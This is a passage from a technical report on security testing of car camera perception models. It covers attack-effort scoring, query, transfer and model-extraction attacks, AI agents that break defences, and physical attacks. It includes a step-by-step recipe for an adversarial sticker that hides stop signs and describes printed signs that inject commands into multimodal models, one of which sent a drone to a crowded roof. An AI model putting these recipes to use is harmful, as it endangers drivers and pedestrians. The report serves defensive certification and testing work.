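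In the query attack, the attacker buys the same camera as a spare part, sets it up in a garage, and shows it thousands of altered signs on a screen. They adjust the pattern based on the camera's output, then print the result. The first person to carry out the attack has to work out how to read that output from the unit's data connection, which might take three months and some specialised electronics. The attacker has unlimited access to the purchased camera but still has to visit the sign at the end, so the opportunity is "easy" rather than "unlimited".

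The laser attack uses a custom device that tracks the approaching car and times its pulses to the camera's exposure. The attack requires experts in both optics and machine learning, about six months, restricted data on the sensor's timing, and several sessions at the roadside. Its score of 39 points is far above any level that a developer can claim to resist.

### After someone publishes the code

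Suppose the manufacturer claims that the camera resists attacks up to Moderate, or 19 points. Before publication, only the patch falls within that level. Once the code for all three attacks is online, the query attack also falls within it, and the laser attack is two points above it. A test that used only the patch would have been complete before publication, but now it would also need to include the query attack, even though the camera hasn't changed.

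The laser attack's total falls the furthest, by 18 points, but it stays above the claimed level because an attacker who has the code must still build the hardware. If a company sold the device ready-made, a proficient buyer might get it working in a week. The equipment would then count as specialised rather than bespoke, and the total would fall to 12.

The query attack can become even easier. The manufacturer installs the same model in every camera of that type, so the first attacker could publish the finished pattern instead of the code. Followers would only have to print it, which scores 2 points, without repeating the three months' work.

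Breier and Hou found a similar drop with an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a control unit while it checks its own software. The attack scores 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for a follower with unlimited access to the unit. The whole difference comes from the time the attack takes, which falls from up to six months to at most a week.

An attack can also become easier when someone finds a simpler method. In a simulation, ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, falsified the lane position that a car's steering system received over the internal network. One version used confidential design data and scored 21 points for the effort required. The other used only information from recorded network traffic and scored 8. Both pushed the car about 1.25 m off course. This wasn't a camera attack,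 but a tester who had scored only the first version would have rated the threat as low instead of high. The 8 points also leave out the time it took to invent the method, so they describe the effort needed to repeat the attack once the method is known.

Certifiers of smart cards, the chips in bank cards and passports, deal with this problem by scoring an attack in two parts: the effort to develop it and the effort to repeat it on another card. According to a comparison in GlobalPlatform slides (2026), time counts for up to 6 points in the first part and up to 10 in the second. ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such distinction. Because cars stay in service for well over a decade, Breier and Hou recommend scoring an attack for a follower who repeats it, unless evidence shows that the attacker must redo the development work on each unit.

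That seems right for cameras, but if testers treat every published method as something an attacker can download, time and expertise hardly separate one attack from another. Most of the remaining points come from access and equipment. Testers can then use the analysis to identify which parts of the system an attacker can reach, and they have to test those parts with strong attacks, much as advocates of worst-case testing want.

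### A pass mark for each kind of fake

Common Criteria's rule that a product fails if a single attack succeeds is hard to apply to a perception model. A detector misses some signs even when nobody attacks it, so a patch that worked once in a thousand approaches would prove little. The tester needs a limit on the attack's success rate. Certification of fingerprint and face recognition offers a working precedent, since attackers there also put an object in front of a sensor.

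Laboratories that follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 test such systems with fake fingers and faces, and report the success rate of each kind of fake separately. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords, uses this approach in its certification programme. It sorts fakes into levels A, B and C, from the least effort to the most. A printed photograph of a face is level A, and a realistic silicone mask is level C. The certification tests cover levels A and B and apply a maximum success rate to each kind of fake.

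Setting a separate limit for each kind of fake prevents a good average from hiding a serious weakness. If nine kinds of fake never work and the tenth works 60% of the time, the average is 6%. The product would pass a test that only limited the average to 10%, although anyone who knew about the tenth fake could get in on most attempts. An average across patches, projections and coloured light could hide a sign camera's weakness to one of them in the same way.

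The level of the limit doesn't carry over as easily. A phone can lock after a few failed attempts, so a fake that works 5% of the time isn't much use to a thief. A patch on a stop sign stays there while cars drive past, so at the same 5%, the cameras in about 50 of the next 1,000 cars would miss the sign. A limit for sign cameras would have to reflect how many cars pass the patch before someone removes it.

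### SESIP for perception models

No comparable certificate exists for automotive perception. The GlobalPlatform slides that recommend SESIP, the lighter certification scheme, come from Jorge Wallace Ruiz of the testing company DEKRA. The slides, *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, present the idea as a question, so it is better read as one expert's proposal than as GlobalPlatform's position.

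Wallace Ruiz drafts a requirement with three blanks: a type of attack, a perturbation limit and a maximum error rate. The model must stay below that rate when an evaluator applies the attack within the limit. The level of certification determines the test. At level 2, evaluators would use random changes or publicly available tools. Level 3 requires state-of-the-art attacks designed for the particular application, and levels 4 and 5 require formal or semi-formal arguments that the model is robust.

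An advantage of the draft is that a certificate would have to state all three values, which BSI's trial audit left partly unclear. Level 2 is its weakest part, because two laboratories could follow the same rule and run tests of very different strength. One could use a publicly available tool that makes random changes, which rarely find the weak points that a gradient attack finds, while the other could use AutoAttack, which is also publicly available.

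The levels also grade how rigorously a model is tested, not how capable an attacker it can resist. A model with a formal proof at level 4 or 5 could still fail against a sticker that takes 2 points of effort. Wallace Ruiz acknowledges that a catalogue of AI attack methods and rules for retrained models are missing. The laboratory or the manufacturer therefore has to choose which attacks to test, whereas with a catalogue SESIP could require every attack up to a certain score, as Common Criteria does.

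### How much the scores depend on the rater

Two competent people can score the same attack differently. Even the worked example in the Common Criteria methodology is inconsistent. An attacker guesses a four-digit code with no repeated digits at 60 attempts an hour. There are 5,026 permitted codes, so the average attack takes

2,513 / 60 ≈ 42 hours.

The methodology gives this attack a total of 1 point "given easy access". But 42 hours falls in the "up to one week" band, worth 1 point, and easy access adds another, which makes 2. The methodology also defines easy access as lasting less than a day, so 42 hours of access is "moderate", worth 4 points, and the total should be 5. All three totals are in the lowest band, so the rating doesn't change. Similar errors could change the rating of an attack near a boundary. The printed patch scored exactly 14 for the first attacker, and one point less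 would have moved it from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic.

Breier and Hou report similar complaints from the car industry. Greiner and colleagues, writing from a supplier's perspective, found that the points often produce inconsistent and unrealistic results, and that analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. In Breier and Hou's own analysis, the electromagnetic attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether the method was already public. Breier and Hou hope their stricter rules will make analysts more consistent, but they haven't measured the effect.

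Choosing attacks under the other two approaches also takes judgement. BSI's auditors had to pick a budget of 0.3, and their paper gives no clear reason for it. Scoring at least divides the judgement into five parts that another person can dispute one at a time. A report should therefore give all five values with reasons, and two people should score each attack independently before comparing results. It is more cautious to test an attack when only a point or two decides whether it falls within the level.

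### Scales made for chips and software

According to Common Criteria, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. Certifiers have made such adjustments before. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has its own scale for devices inside protective casings and scores access to samples separately from the window of opportunity. According to the GlobalPlatform slides, connected devices receive regular updates while smart cards often can't, and remote attacks on connected devices usually matter more than physical ones.

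Nobody seems to have agreed on an equivalent scale for cameras. Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing from their reference values and write that it needs its own interpretation. For example, the number of samples matters for chips because an attack may destroy several of them, but showing a sign to a camera does no damage. A roadside attack depends on whether the attacker can act unseen and how long the patch will stay up, and the five factors cover this only loosely.

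They also don't include the chance that someone notices the attack. In the lane-keeping simulation, the usual ISO/SAE 21434 calculation gave the same maximum risk value of 5 to a subtle attack based on recorded traffic and to crude random signals. The best monitoring software flagged 99.9% of the random signals but at most 2.4% of the subtle ones. To account for this, ud din and Ahmed make their own addition to the standard, multiplying part of the risk formula by the share of the attack that the monitors miss. This reduces the risk value to 1.01 for the random signals but only to 4.91 for the subtle attack. For a patch, a tester could measure how often passers-by report it, although a car may run the stop sign before anyone does.

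According to Breier and Hou, an earlier study by Schröder and Breier of machine-learning models for automated driving concluded that a single value, such as a total, cannot express the attacker's effort. For example, the query attack takes a follower 10 points, 4 of them for equipment that a security researcher may already own. A vandal with a printer doesn't own it and would find the patch much easier. The total is the same for both attackers, so a tester who knows which attackers matter should compare the five factors with what those people have.

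A low total doesn't mean an attack is likely either. Under Common Criteria, motivation counts when developers choose the level to claim, but it gets no points because it is hard to derive a probability from it. The patch's score of 2 won't persuade someone who believes that nobody wants to attack sign cameras, because it measures only how little an attacker would need. The scores for the three attacks here also rest on estimates of time and skill, which experiments with real cameras could replace.

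## What an attack costs in knowledge, queries, time and money

The scores for the printed patch and the query attack rested on guesses about how well someone without the model file can attack a camera, and the three views disagree on the same point. If outsiders can attack almost as well as someone who has the file, a white-box test fairly measures what they could do, and keeping the model secret does little to protect the manufacturer. Otherwise, the test mostly measures attacks that no real attacker could carry out.

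An attacker without access to the model's internals can compute the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one, query the real model and adjust the input after each output, or use many queries to train a copy of the model and attack the copy. Researchers have measured all three methods, though mostly on classifiers rather than the detectors that cars use.

### Transfer from a substitute

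A transfer attack requires a substitute model and a computer, but no contact with the target until the attack itself. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, which the attacker usually can't check in advance.

Some of the most detailed recent measurements concern multimodal language models, which answer questions about images and which some researchers want to use for driving. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, tried to make such models report a stop sign that wasn't there. They took 992 photographs without stop signs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and treated each one as follows:

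1. They gave GPT-4o a list of the objects in the scene and had it pick a region where someone could plausibly put a patch.
2. They used GPT-4o's drawing tool to make a picture that matched the false description they wanted.
3. They ran the patched photograph and the drawn picture through several substitute image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers.
4. They changed the patch by gradient steps until the two lists were as alike as possible, while shrinking it to a set size.

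The gradients came only from the substitutes. The table gives the share of photographs on which the attack and three earlier methods succeeded against three commercial models.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPatch (2022) | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| IAP (2024) | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| FOA-Attack (2025) | 34.3% | 24.1% | 13.4% |
| PhysPatch (2025) | 40.3% | 26.1% | 14.5% |

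The newer methods fooled GPT-4o on more than a third of the photographs. A tester who had tried only DAPatch and IAP would have reported that transfer hardly worked on that model. FOA-Attack and PhysPatch both match the features of a target picture, and FOA-Attack did almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from this matching rather than from how PhysPatch places and shapes its patch.

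Only the companies have these models' parameters, so there is no white-box result to compare with the 40%. The researchers also designed each patch for a single photograph and pasted it in digitally. An attacker at the roadside needs one patch that works on frames they have never seen.

Guo and colleagues left out DriveLM and Dolphins, two models built for driving, because they considered them too closely fitted to particular datasets. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used both. To make the models answer wrongly, 54 teams altered the images from six car cameras, and could also add text to the questions. In the first phase, the teams knew that their target was a DriveLM model. In the second, the organisers averaged the scores on that model and on Dolphins, without telling the teams what the second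 model was. Each team could submit at most twice a day, or about 40 times over the 20 days of the second phase, which was too few to search by trial and error.

The team that won the first phase came fifth in the final ranking, and the team that had been 18th came second after switching to an attack designed to transfer. The scores reward both wrong answers and small changes to the images and text, so they aren't success rates. Still, the change in ranking suggests that the attack with the best white-box result may be a poor choice for a transfer test. The winners combined local blurring with distracting characters drawn into the images. Text in the scene persistently fooled these models, and it is cheap to print.

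### Queries that return scores

An attacker who can query the real model can test whether an attack works instead of guessing. How fast they make progress depends on what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence and can tell whether a change helped even if the label stayed the same. In a decision-based attack, they see only the label.

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, is score-based. It changes square regions at random positions and uses almost the whole perturbation budget at every step. When Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced it in *Square Attack* (2019), it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best comparable attack of the time.

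*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a patch attack on object detectors. In each round, it picks a position for the patch, favouring the kinds of position that have worked so far. It then tries several random variations of the patch's pattern and shifts the pattern towards those that lowered the detector's confidence most. The patch grows only when progress stalls. An attack succeeds if confidence in the original object drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less.

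| Detector | Success rate | Median patch area (share of image) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |

The query counts are uncertain because another table in the paper gives different medians, 49 for YOLOv5 and 8 for Faster R-CNN, without explanation. The paper also lists a confidence drop of only 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, below the 0.25 required for success, so that column may be mislabeled.

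PatchBandit also shows that an attacker can save queries, and therefore time, by using a larger, more visible patch. With a fixed patch of 160 × 160 pixels, which covered about 15% of the image, the attack on YOLOv5 needed a median of 133 queries instead of 1,079 and succeeded 71.1% of the time.

### A label-only attack step by step

A car's camera may report only that it has seen a stop sign. RayS, a decision-based attack from 2020, needs no more than that. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe it in terms of a direction *d*, a list with +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and the distance the image has to move in that direction before its label changes:

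*g*(*d*) = the smallest *r* > 0 for which *f*(*x* + *r* · *d*) ≠ *y*.

The attacker looks for a direction with *g*(*d*) ≤ ε:

1. Set every entry of *d* to +1, which brightens the whole image evenly. Find *g*(*d*) by trying the middle of the possible range, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. About eight queries locate it to the nearest of 255 steps.
2. Split the pixel values into two halves. Flip the signs in the first half and measure the distance again. Keep the flip if the distance got shorter and undo it otherwise, then do the same with the second half.
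3. Split the values into quarters, eighths and ever smaller groups, and repeat.
4. Stop when the distance is within the budget or the queries run out.

Suppose an attacker must brighten a photograph of a stop sign by 130 steps before the model mislabels it. Darkening the top half while brightening the bottom reduces the change needed to 90 steps, so the attacker keeps that pattern. Darkening the bottom half as well raises it to 110, so they undo that. Reversing the change in one of the quarters might then bring it down to 70. Once it reaches 12, the attack has succeeded within a budget of 0.05, or 12.75 steps.

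The attacker is in effect guessing the signs of the gradient, which PGD computes directly from the model. Liu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that searches of this kind approach the result of a white-box attack that takes a single gradient step. An attacker who gets the signs right for only the largest 20% to 30% of the gradient's values can fool a classifier on more than 70% of images.

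Later attacks waste fewer queries. ADBA compares two directions instead of measuring each one precisely. Liu and colleagues' attack, DPAttack, starts from a better direction, a noise pattern based on how much the photograph varies at coarse and fine scales, which it computes without any queries. On average, the label changes after about 20 steps in that direction, compared with about 132 for the uniform brightening that RayS starts with.

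Liu and colleagues also tried DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services with a budget of 0.05, and it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average. The best version succeeded on 43.5% of images against Faster R-CNN within 50 queries. These attacks are untargeted, and targeted ones need more queries. The targeted attack in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original. It needed 251 queries on average to cover 60% of that distance, which still leaves a visible difference. The next fastest method needed 845.

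### Copying the model

In an extraction attack, the attacker sends many images to the target model, records the outputs and trains a substitute model on the pairs. They can then run PGD on the substitute as often as they like and use the resulting adversarial images against the target.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, studied how researchers evaluate such attacks on image classifiers. Papers commonly report three figures, where *f* is the target and *f̂* the copy:

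- Accuracy is the share of test images with *f̂*(*x*) = *y*.
- Fidelity is the share with *f̂*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), so a copy also scores for repeating the target's mistakes.
- Transferability is the share of adversarial examples for *f̂* that fool *f* too.

For attack testing, the most important property of a copied model is transferability, meaning how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the camera. A copy could agree with the camera on 95% of ordinary signs and still transfer poorly if its gradients point in different directions from the camera's.

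The 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed don't give a typical success rate. Few stated a threat model, and in some the experiments didn't match the one stated. The attackers' data ranged from images from the same source as the target's training data to no real images, and some attackers saw confidence scores while others saw only labels. Only a small fraction of the attacks were comparable with one another, and work on detectors and driving systems was still scattered. In its trial audit, BSI was able to train its own sign classifier on a public collection, so an attacker who wants to copy one would have little trouble finding images.

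Extraction usually takes far more queries than attacking a single image. Oliynyk and colleagues sort query budgets into bands that include 10,000 to 100,000 and 100,000 to a million. But the attacker only has to copy the model once. If a copy takes 100,000 queries and a direct attack takes 1,000 for each new pattern, copying uses fewer queries overall once the attacker needs more than 100 patterns. A vandal targeting one stop sign therefore has no reason to copy the model, but someone who sells patches might.

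Someone who owns the camera may also be able to skip the queries. Researchers have recovered details of a model's architecture or parameters from a device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Oliynyk and colleagues leave these attacks out because they need a different kind of access, but anyone who buys the camera as a spare part has that access.

### From queries to hours

Query counts mean little until someone converts them into effort. As an illustration, suppose an attacker buys the camera unit, points it at a screen and shows it a new version of the sign every two seconds. Then 10,000 queries take

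10,000 × 2 s = 20,000 s ≈ 5.6 hours.

The attacker can start the script in the evening and collect the result in the morning. The other rows in this table change one assumption at a time, and all the numbers are invented:

| Situation | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased unit that outputs scores | 10,000 × 2 s | 5.6 hours |
| Unstable readings, so each image needs five showings | 50,000 × 2 s | 28 hours |
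| Hidden scores, so the attack needs ten times the queries | 100,000 × 2 s | 56 hours |
| Sealed unit in a car, read from the dashboard every 30 s | 10,000 × 30 s | 3.5 days |
| Limit of one query a minute | 10,000 × 60 s | 6.9 days |
| Limit of 100 queries a day | 10,000 / 100 | 100 days |

Hiding the scores probably helps less than the table suggests, at least for an undefended classifier, because DPAttack often needs only a few dozen labels. Rate limits have the largest effect, but they suit online services better than driving cameras, which have to process many frames a second.

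Sealing the unit works differently, because most of the effort comes before the first query. If the attacker needs three months to read the camera's output, as in the earlier estimate for the query attack, it matters little whether the queries then take six hours or sixty. On the points scale, anything up to a day scores zero for time, and one query every two seconds allows 43,200 queries in a day. At that rate, PatchBandit's median of 1,079 queries would take 36 minutes, and the conflicting figure of 49 would take less than two. Estimating the set-up carefully therefore matters more for a realistic effort score than counting queries.

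An online service can also watch for suspicious queries. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Blacklight, a defence that looks for many near-identical images, detected six earlier attacks in 95% to 100% of cases and the ordinary version of DPAttack in about three quarters. When they added random noise to each DPAttack query, Blacklight detected none, and the attack succeeded on up to 43% of images within 100 queries. Avoiding detection can take many more queries, though an owner testing a camera in a garage has no need to avoid it. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), one earlier stealthy attack makes about ten million queries for every 1,000 that might raise an alarm. At one query every two seconds, ten million would take 231 days.

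Queries can also cost money. If a service charged a hypothetical $1.50 per 1,000 images, 10,000 queries would cost $15. Queries to a purchased camera cost only electricity, so the main expenses are the camera and the skilled person's time.

### Plotting success against effort

A success rate at a single limit shows little of the knowledge, queries, time and money an attack requires. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of a public toolkit for attack tests, recommends reporting performance as a function of attack effort, such as perturbation size or the number of queries. Of these two, only the number of queries measures what the attacker has to do, so perturbation size belongs on a separate plot.

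Liu and colleagues' tests of label-only attacks provide the points for such a plot. The tests used 200 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The second column converts the query counts to times at one query every two seconds, but doesn't account for whether a camera facing a screen would register such small changes.

| Queries allowed | Time | HSJA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
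|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 min | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 3.3 min | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 6.7 min | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 17 min | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 33 min | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 2.8 h | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting an attack's success rate against the effort it takes, in queries or time, gives a rising curve. The curve shows what share of images an attacker can expect to fool with a given effort, and how much effort a given success rate requires. To fool half the images, RayS needs about 200 queries, ADBA about 100 and DPAttack about 50.

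A success-rate curve can flatten because the model resists the attack or because the attack has got stuck. HSJA's success rate stays near 21% however many queries it gets. Three other attacks fool the same model on every image, so a tester who had run only HSJA might have wrongly concluded that the model withstands label-only attacks. A report should therefore plot the highest success rate of any attack at each level of effort.

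Small differences between curves may be due to chance. With 200 images, a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, so the four-point gap between ADBA and DPAttack at 200 queries is only weak evidence that DPAttack is better. The gap of more than 30 points at 50 queries is much less likely to be due to chance.

Average query counts can also mislead, because they usually cover only successful attacks. An attack that fails on every difficult image will have a low average. With a limit of 5,000 queries, DPAttack used an average of 180 queries and a median of 39, because a few images needed far more queries than the rest.

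Transfer attacks are at the left edge of the plot because they take no queries. The curve for an extraction attack stays at zero until the copy of the model is ready, then jumps. If the attacker first needs three months to read the camera's output, the query curve moves three months to the right.

An outsider who can query an ordinary classifier can succeed about as often as an insider. With 5,000 queries, label-only attacks reached a 100% success rate, so a white-box attack couldn't do better. The comparison is less clear for models that developers have hardened. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the best label-only attack succeeded on 50.5% of images within 1,000 queries, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much more often a white-box attack would have succeeded. The query results support white-box testing for any camera that people can buy and query, even if the manufacturer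 closely guards the model file. The argument is weaker for a model that outsiders can't query, because an outsider who can only transfer an attack seems to do much worse.

### AI systems that write attacks

Public code, such as PatchBandit's, lets an attacker use a known method without having to program it. Adapting a method to an unfamiliar defence still takes skill, but AI systems have begun to provide that skill.

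*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences for image classifiers on their own. It contains 51 working defence implementations from research papers and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The language model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit on the size of the change, 8/255 for colour photographs. The defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

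The researchers had the system work in four steps: run the defence on an image, make the calculation differentiable so that it has a gradient, try one gradient step, and extend that to a full PGD attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of the 40 failures therefore came at the first step, when the system couldn't get someone else's untidy code into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Each defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 to attack, depending on the model.

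In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best combination of systems broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research ones. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about a year earlier, broke 13%. More recent figures are hard to find, and in March 2026 the public table of runs in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% probably understates what current models can do, because the main obstacle was ordinary programming, at which language models have improved a great deal.

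These systems had the defence's source code, so the benchmark measures how cheap a white-box attack has become for someone who already has the model. Other tests cover different parts of the work:

- On the image-evasion challenges in *AIRTBench* (2025), GPT-4.5 succeeded 48.8% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47.5%.
- Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, had AI agents mix and retune three known image attacks for each picture, and reported better transfer between models.
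- In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack algorithms against language models that beat more than 30 existing ones.
- Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, had coding agents write attacks and defences against each other for a driving system and a walking robot. Over eight generations the defenders repaired particular failures, but the results did not establish lasting robustness.

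No AI system in these studies designed a patch against a commercial car camera from start to finish, but the studies make it plausible that someone will soon try to use one that way.

### How long a set of attacks stays current

The number of queries needed to fool a model on half the images fell from about 200 with RayS in 2020 to about 50 with DPAttack in January 2026. That saves five minutes for someone working with a camera in a garage. An AI system that does several weeks of an expert's work for a few dollars saves far more, so a tester should follow automated attacks more closely than reductions in query counts.

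An attack set can go out of date quickly. A different method could have raised the attack success rate in a transfer test on GPT-4o from under 2% to 40%, and the share of research defences that a single language model could break more than doubled in about a year. Testers should therefore probably review their attack set at least once a year. This fits UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to report on new attacks at least annually.

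The tester should review the set of attacks earlier if, for example, a published attack matches the success of the tester's best with half the effort, or someone releases working code for a method the tester had left out as too difficult. It also makes sense to give a current AI system the camera's software and a few days to look for an attack, and to update the set if it finds one the test team missed.

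Running a fixed set of attacks allows a fair comparison between this year's camera and last year's, although Lee and colleagues criticise existing automated suites for running the same attacks in the same order whatever the target. A tester can keep the comparison and stay current by running a small fixed core every time, alongside a second group of attacks that changes with the state of the art. The pass or fail verdict should depend on the strongest result from either group. If accuracy falls only under the newer attacks, the attackers have improved, but if it also falls under the fixed core, something has probably changed in the camera.

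## Whether digital attacks predict physical ones

Most of the success rates for transfer and query attacks come from tests that alter stored images. An attacker at the roadside has to get the same effect through a printer, daylight, a lens and an image sensor. A tester therefore needs to know whether a good score against altered pixels helps predict how well a system will resist stickers, projectors or tape on the camera.

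Whether digital attacks predict physical ones matters because a computer can run thousands of digital tests overnight, while a physical test takes a vehicle, a closed road and several people. According to a demo abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), researchers run end-to-end security tests of self-driving systems mainly in simulation because of cost and safety.

### Why small changes get lost on the way

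Suppose someone prints a perturbation of 8 steps per pixel and fixes it over a stop sign. In a fine pattern of this kind, one pixel may be 8 steps too bright and its neighbour 8 steps too dark. If the car's camera moves sideways by half a pixel relative to the print, each pixel collects half its light from the bright spot and half from the dark one:

(8 − 8) / 2 = 0.

A printed perturbation of at most 8 colour steps per pixel would work only from one exact spot, and even there the printer's colour errors can easily be larger than the perturbation. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks based on small perturbations often fail under real-world noise and changing conditions. Attackers at the roadside therefore use coarse changes that are large enough for a camera to pick up from many positions.

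### Optimising for many views at once

The usual way to make a pattern survive is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues also used against randomised defences. Let *q* be the pattern on a sticker, *x* a photograph of the scene, and *t* one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle, a brightness and a printing error. *A*(*x*, *q*, *t*) is the photograph with the sticker drawn in as it would look under those conditions. The attacker searches for the pattern *q* that maximises

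E[ *L*(*A*(*x*, *q*, *t*), *y*) ], with *t* drawn at random from *T*.

E means the average, *L* is the loss, *y* is the correct answer, and *T* is the whole range of conditions the attacker wants to cover. The pattern must also stay within a physical budget, such as a maximum sticker size. Nobody can calculate the average over every possible condition, so at each step the software draws *N* photographs and sets of conditions and uses

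(1/*N*) · Σ *L*(*A*(*x*ₙ, *q*, *t*ₙ), *y*).

It then follows the gradient of this average, much as PGD follows the gradient for one image.

Averaging the score over several views can change which pattern an attacker chooses. In a hypothetical example, a detector discards any box that scores below 0.5, and the attacker has five views of a stop sign. Pattern A lowers the sign's score to 0.05 in the first view but leaves it at 0.90 in the other four. Pattern B lowers it to 0.40 in all five. An attacker who looks only at the first view will choose A, which hides the sign only in that view. The average scores are 0.73 for A and 0.40 for B, so an attacker who averages will choose B, which hides the sign in all five.

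Testers choose the range *T*, so a test report should state it along with ε. If *T* includes only noon sunlight, the attack's failure at dusk is weak evidence that a more careful attacker would also fail.

### From optimisation to a printed sticker

Take a stop sign 75 cm across and a camera in which one pixel covers 2 cm of the sign at a distance of 40 m and 5 mm at 10 m. The attacker wants to hide the sign with a sticker of 20 × 20 cm. The sticker will be only 10 pixels wide at 40 m and 40 pixels wide at 10 m. All the numbers in these steps are illustrative:

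1. Drive towards the sign several times, in sun and under cloud, and record 500 frames between 40 m and 10 m. Set 100 of them aside.
2. Divide the sticker into 40 × 40 squares of 5 mm and fill them with random colours. The camera couldn't resolve smaller squares even at 10 m.
3. Pick 32 of the other 400 frames. Draw the sticker into each one with a slightly different tilt, brightness, blur and position.
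4. Run the detector on the 32 frames and average the gradients of a loss that lowers the best remaining "stop sign" box.
5. Adjust the colours, and replace any that the printer can't produce with the nearest one it can. Return to step 3, and stop when the results on the 100 reserved frames no longer improve.
6. Print a chart of colours and photograph it with the camera. If pure green (0, 255, 0) comes back as (45, 160, 85), add that error to step 3 and run the optimisation again.
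7. Print the sticker on matt paper, because gloss would reflect the sky, put it on the sign and drive past.

If the sticker fails on the road, the tester can use the 100 reserved frames to find out why. If it also fails on those frames, it fits the other 400 too closely. If it works on them, the simulated printing or lighting was probably wrong. Either way, the tester has learned little about how robust the detector is.

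The test also needs a control, because any sticker that covers part of the sign could make the detector miss it. The tester should repeat the drive with a plain grey sticker of the same size. If the detector misses the sign in 15% of frames with the grey sticker and 60% with the optimised one, the pattern accounts for the 45-percentage-point difference.

### Signs that give orders

An attack on a multimodal language model can use words instead of the abstract pattern, because the model can read. Burbano and colleagues steered these models with signs carrying short commands, such as "Proceed". They assumed a black-box attacker who can query the model and knows its instructions.

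For each task, a language model generated short phrases, using feedback on which ones had worked, until it had a list of ten. A search program then tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, kept the best and sampled more like them. It scored each sign by the number of photographs in a set for which the model under attack gave the answer the attacker wanted. This is the same idea as expectation over transformation, but it counts successes instead of using the loss and doesn't need a gradient.

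They tried three tasks with GPT-4o:

- With DriveLM's questions about driving scenes, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action on 81.8% of images.
- In a simulated emergency landing, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The sign sent it to the crowded roof on 72.8% of images.
- In CloudTrack, which looks for a described object from the air, a sign on a civilian car made the model report it as the police car on 92.0% of images.

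An earlier method that writes a separate sign for each image reached 55.7%, 6.3% and 77.0%.

The landing task also shows that an attack optimised for one view can work less well on others. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each image, success rose from 72.8% to 84.4%. On images not used in the design, these signs worked only 48.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the sign designed for many images. A tester who reported only the images used in the design would have picked the attack that works less well on new images.

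The choice of words mattered more than the colours, although colours also helped. In the landing task, phrases from the list succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain high-contrast lettering and 72.8% when the program also chose the colours. For CloudTrack, plain lettering alone succeeded 86.5% of the time. At least on some tasks, therefore, an attacker with a printer and a good phrase can often succeed without much optimisation.

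A robustness score at 8/255 is largely unrelated to whether a model will follow instructions written on a sign. In these attacks, the model reads the sign correctly but wrongly follows it. In one test with a small robot car, GPT-4o wrote that driving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because a sign on the obstacle had an instruction to go forward.

### Physical budgets

A sign with large letters breaks any per-pixel limit, and so does a sticker. The tester needs limits that describe what someone can do in the street:

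| Budget | Example for a sticker on a stop sign |
|---|---|
| Printed area | At most 400 cm², about 9% of a sign 75 cm across |
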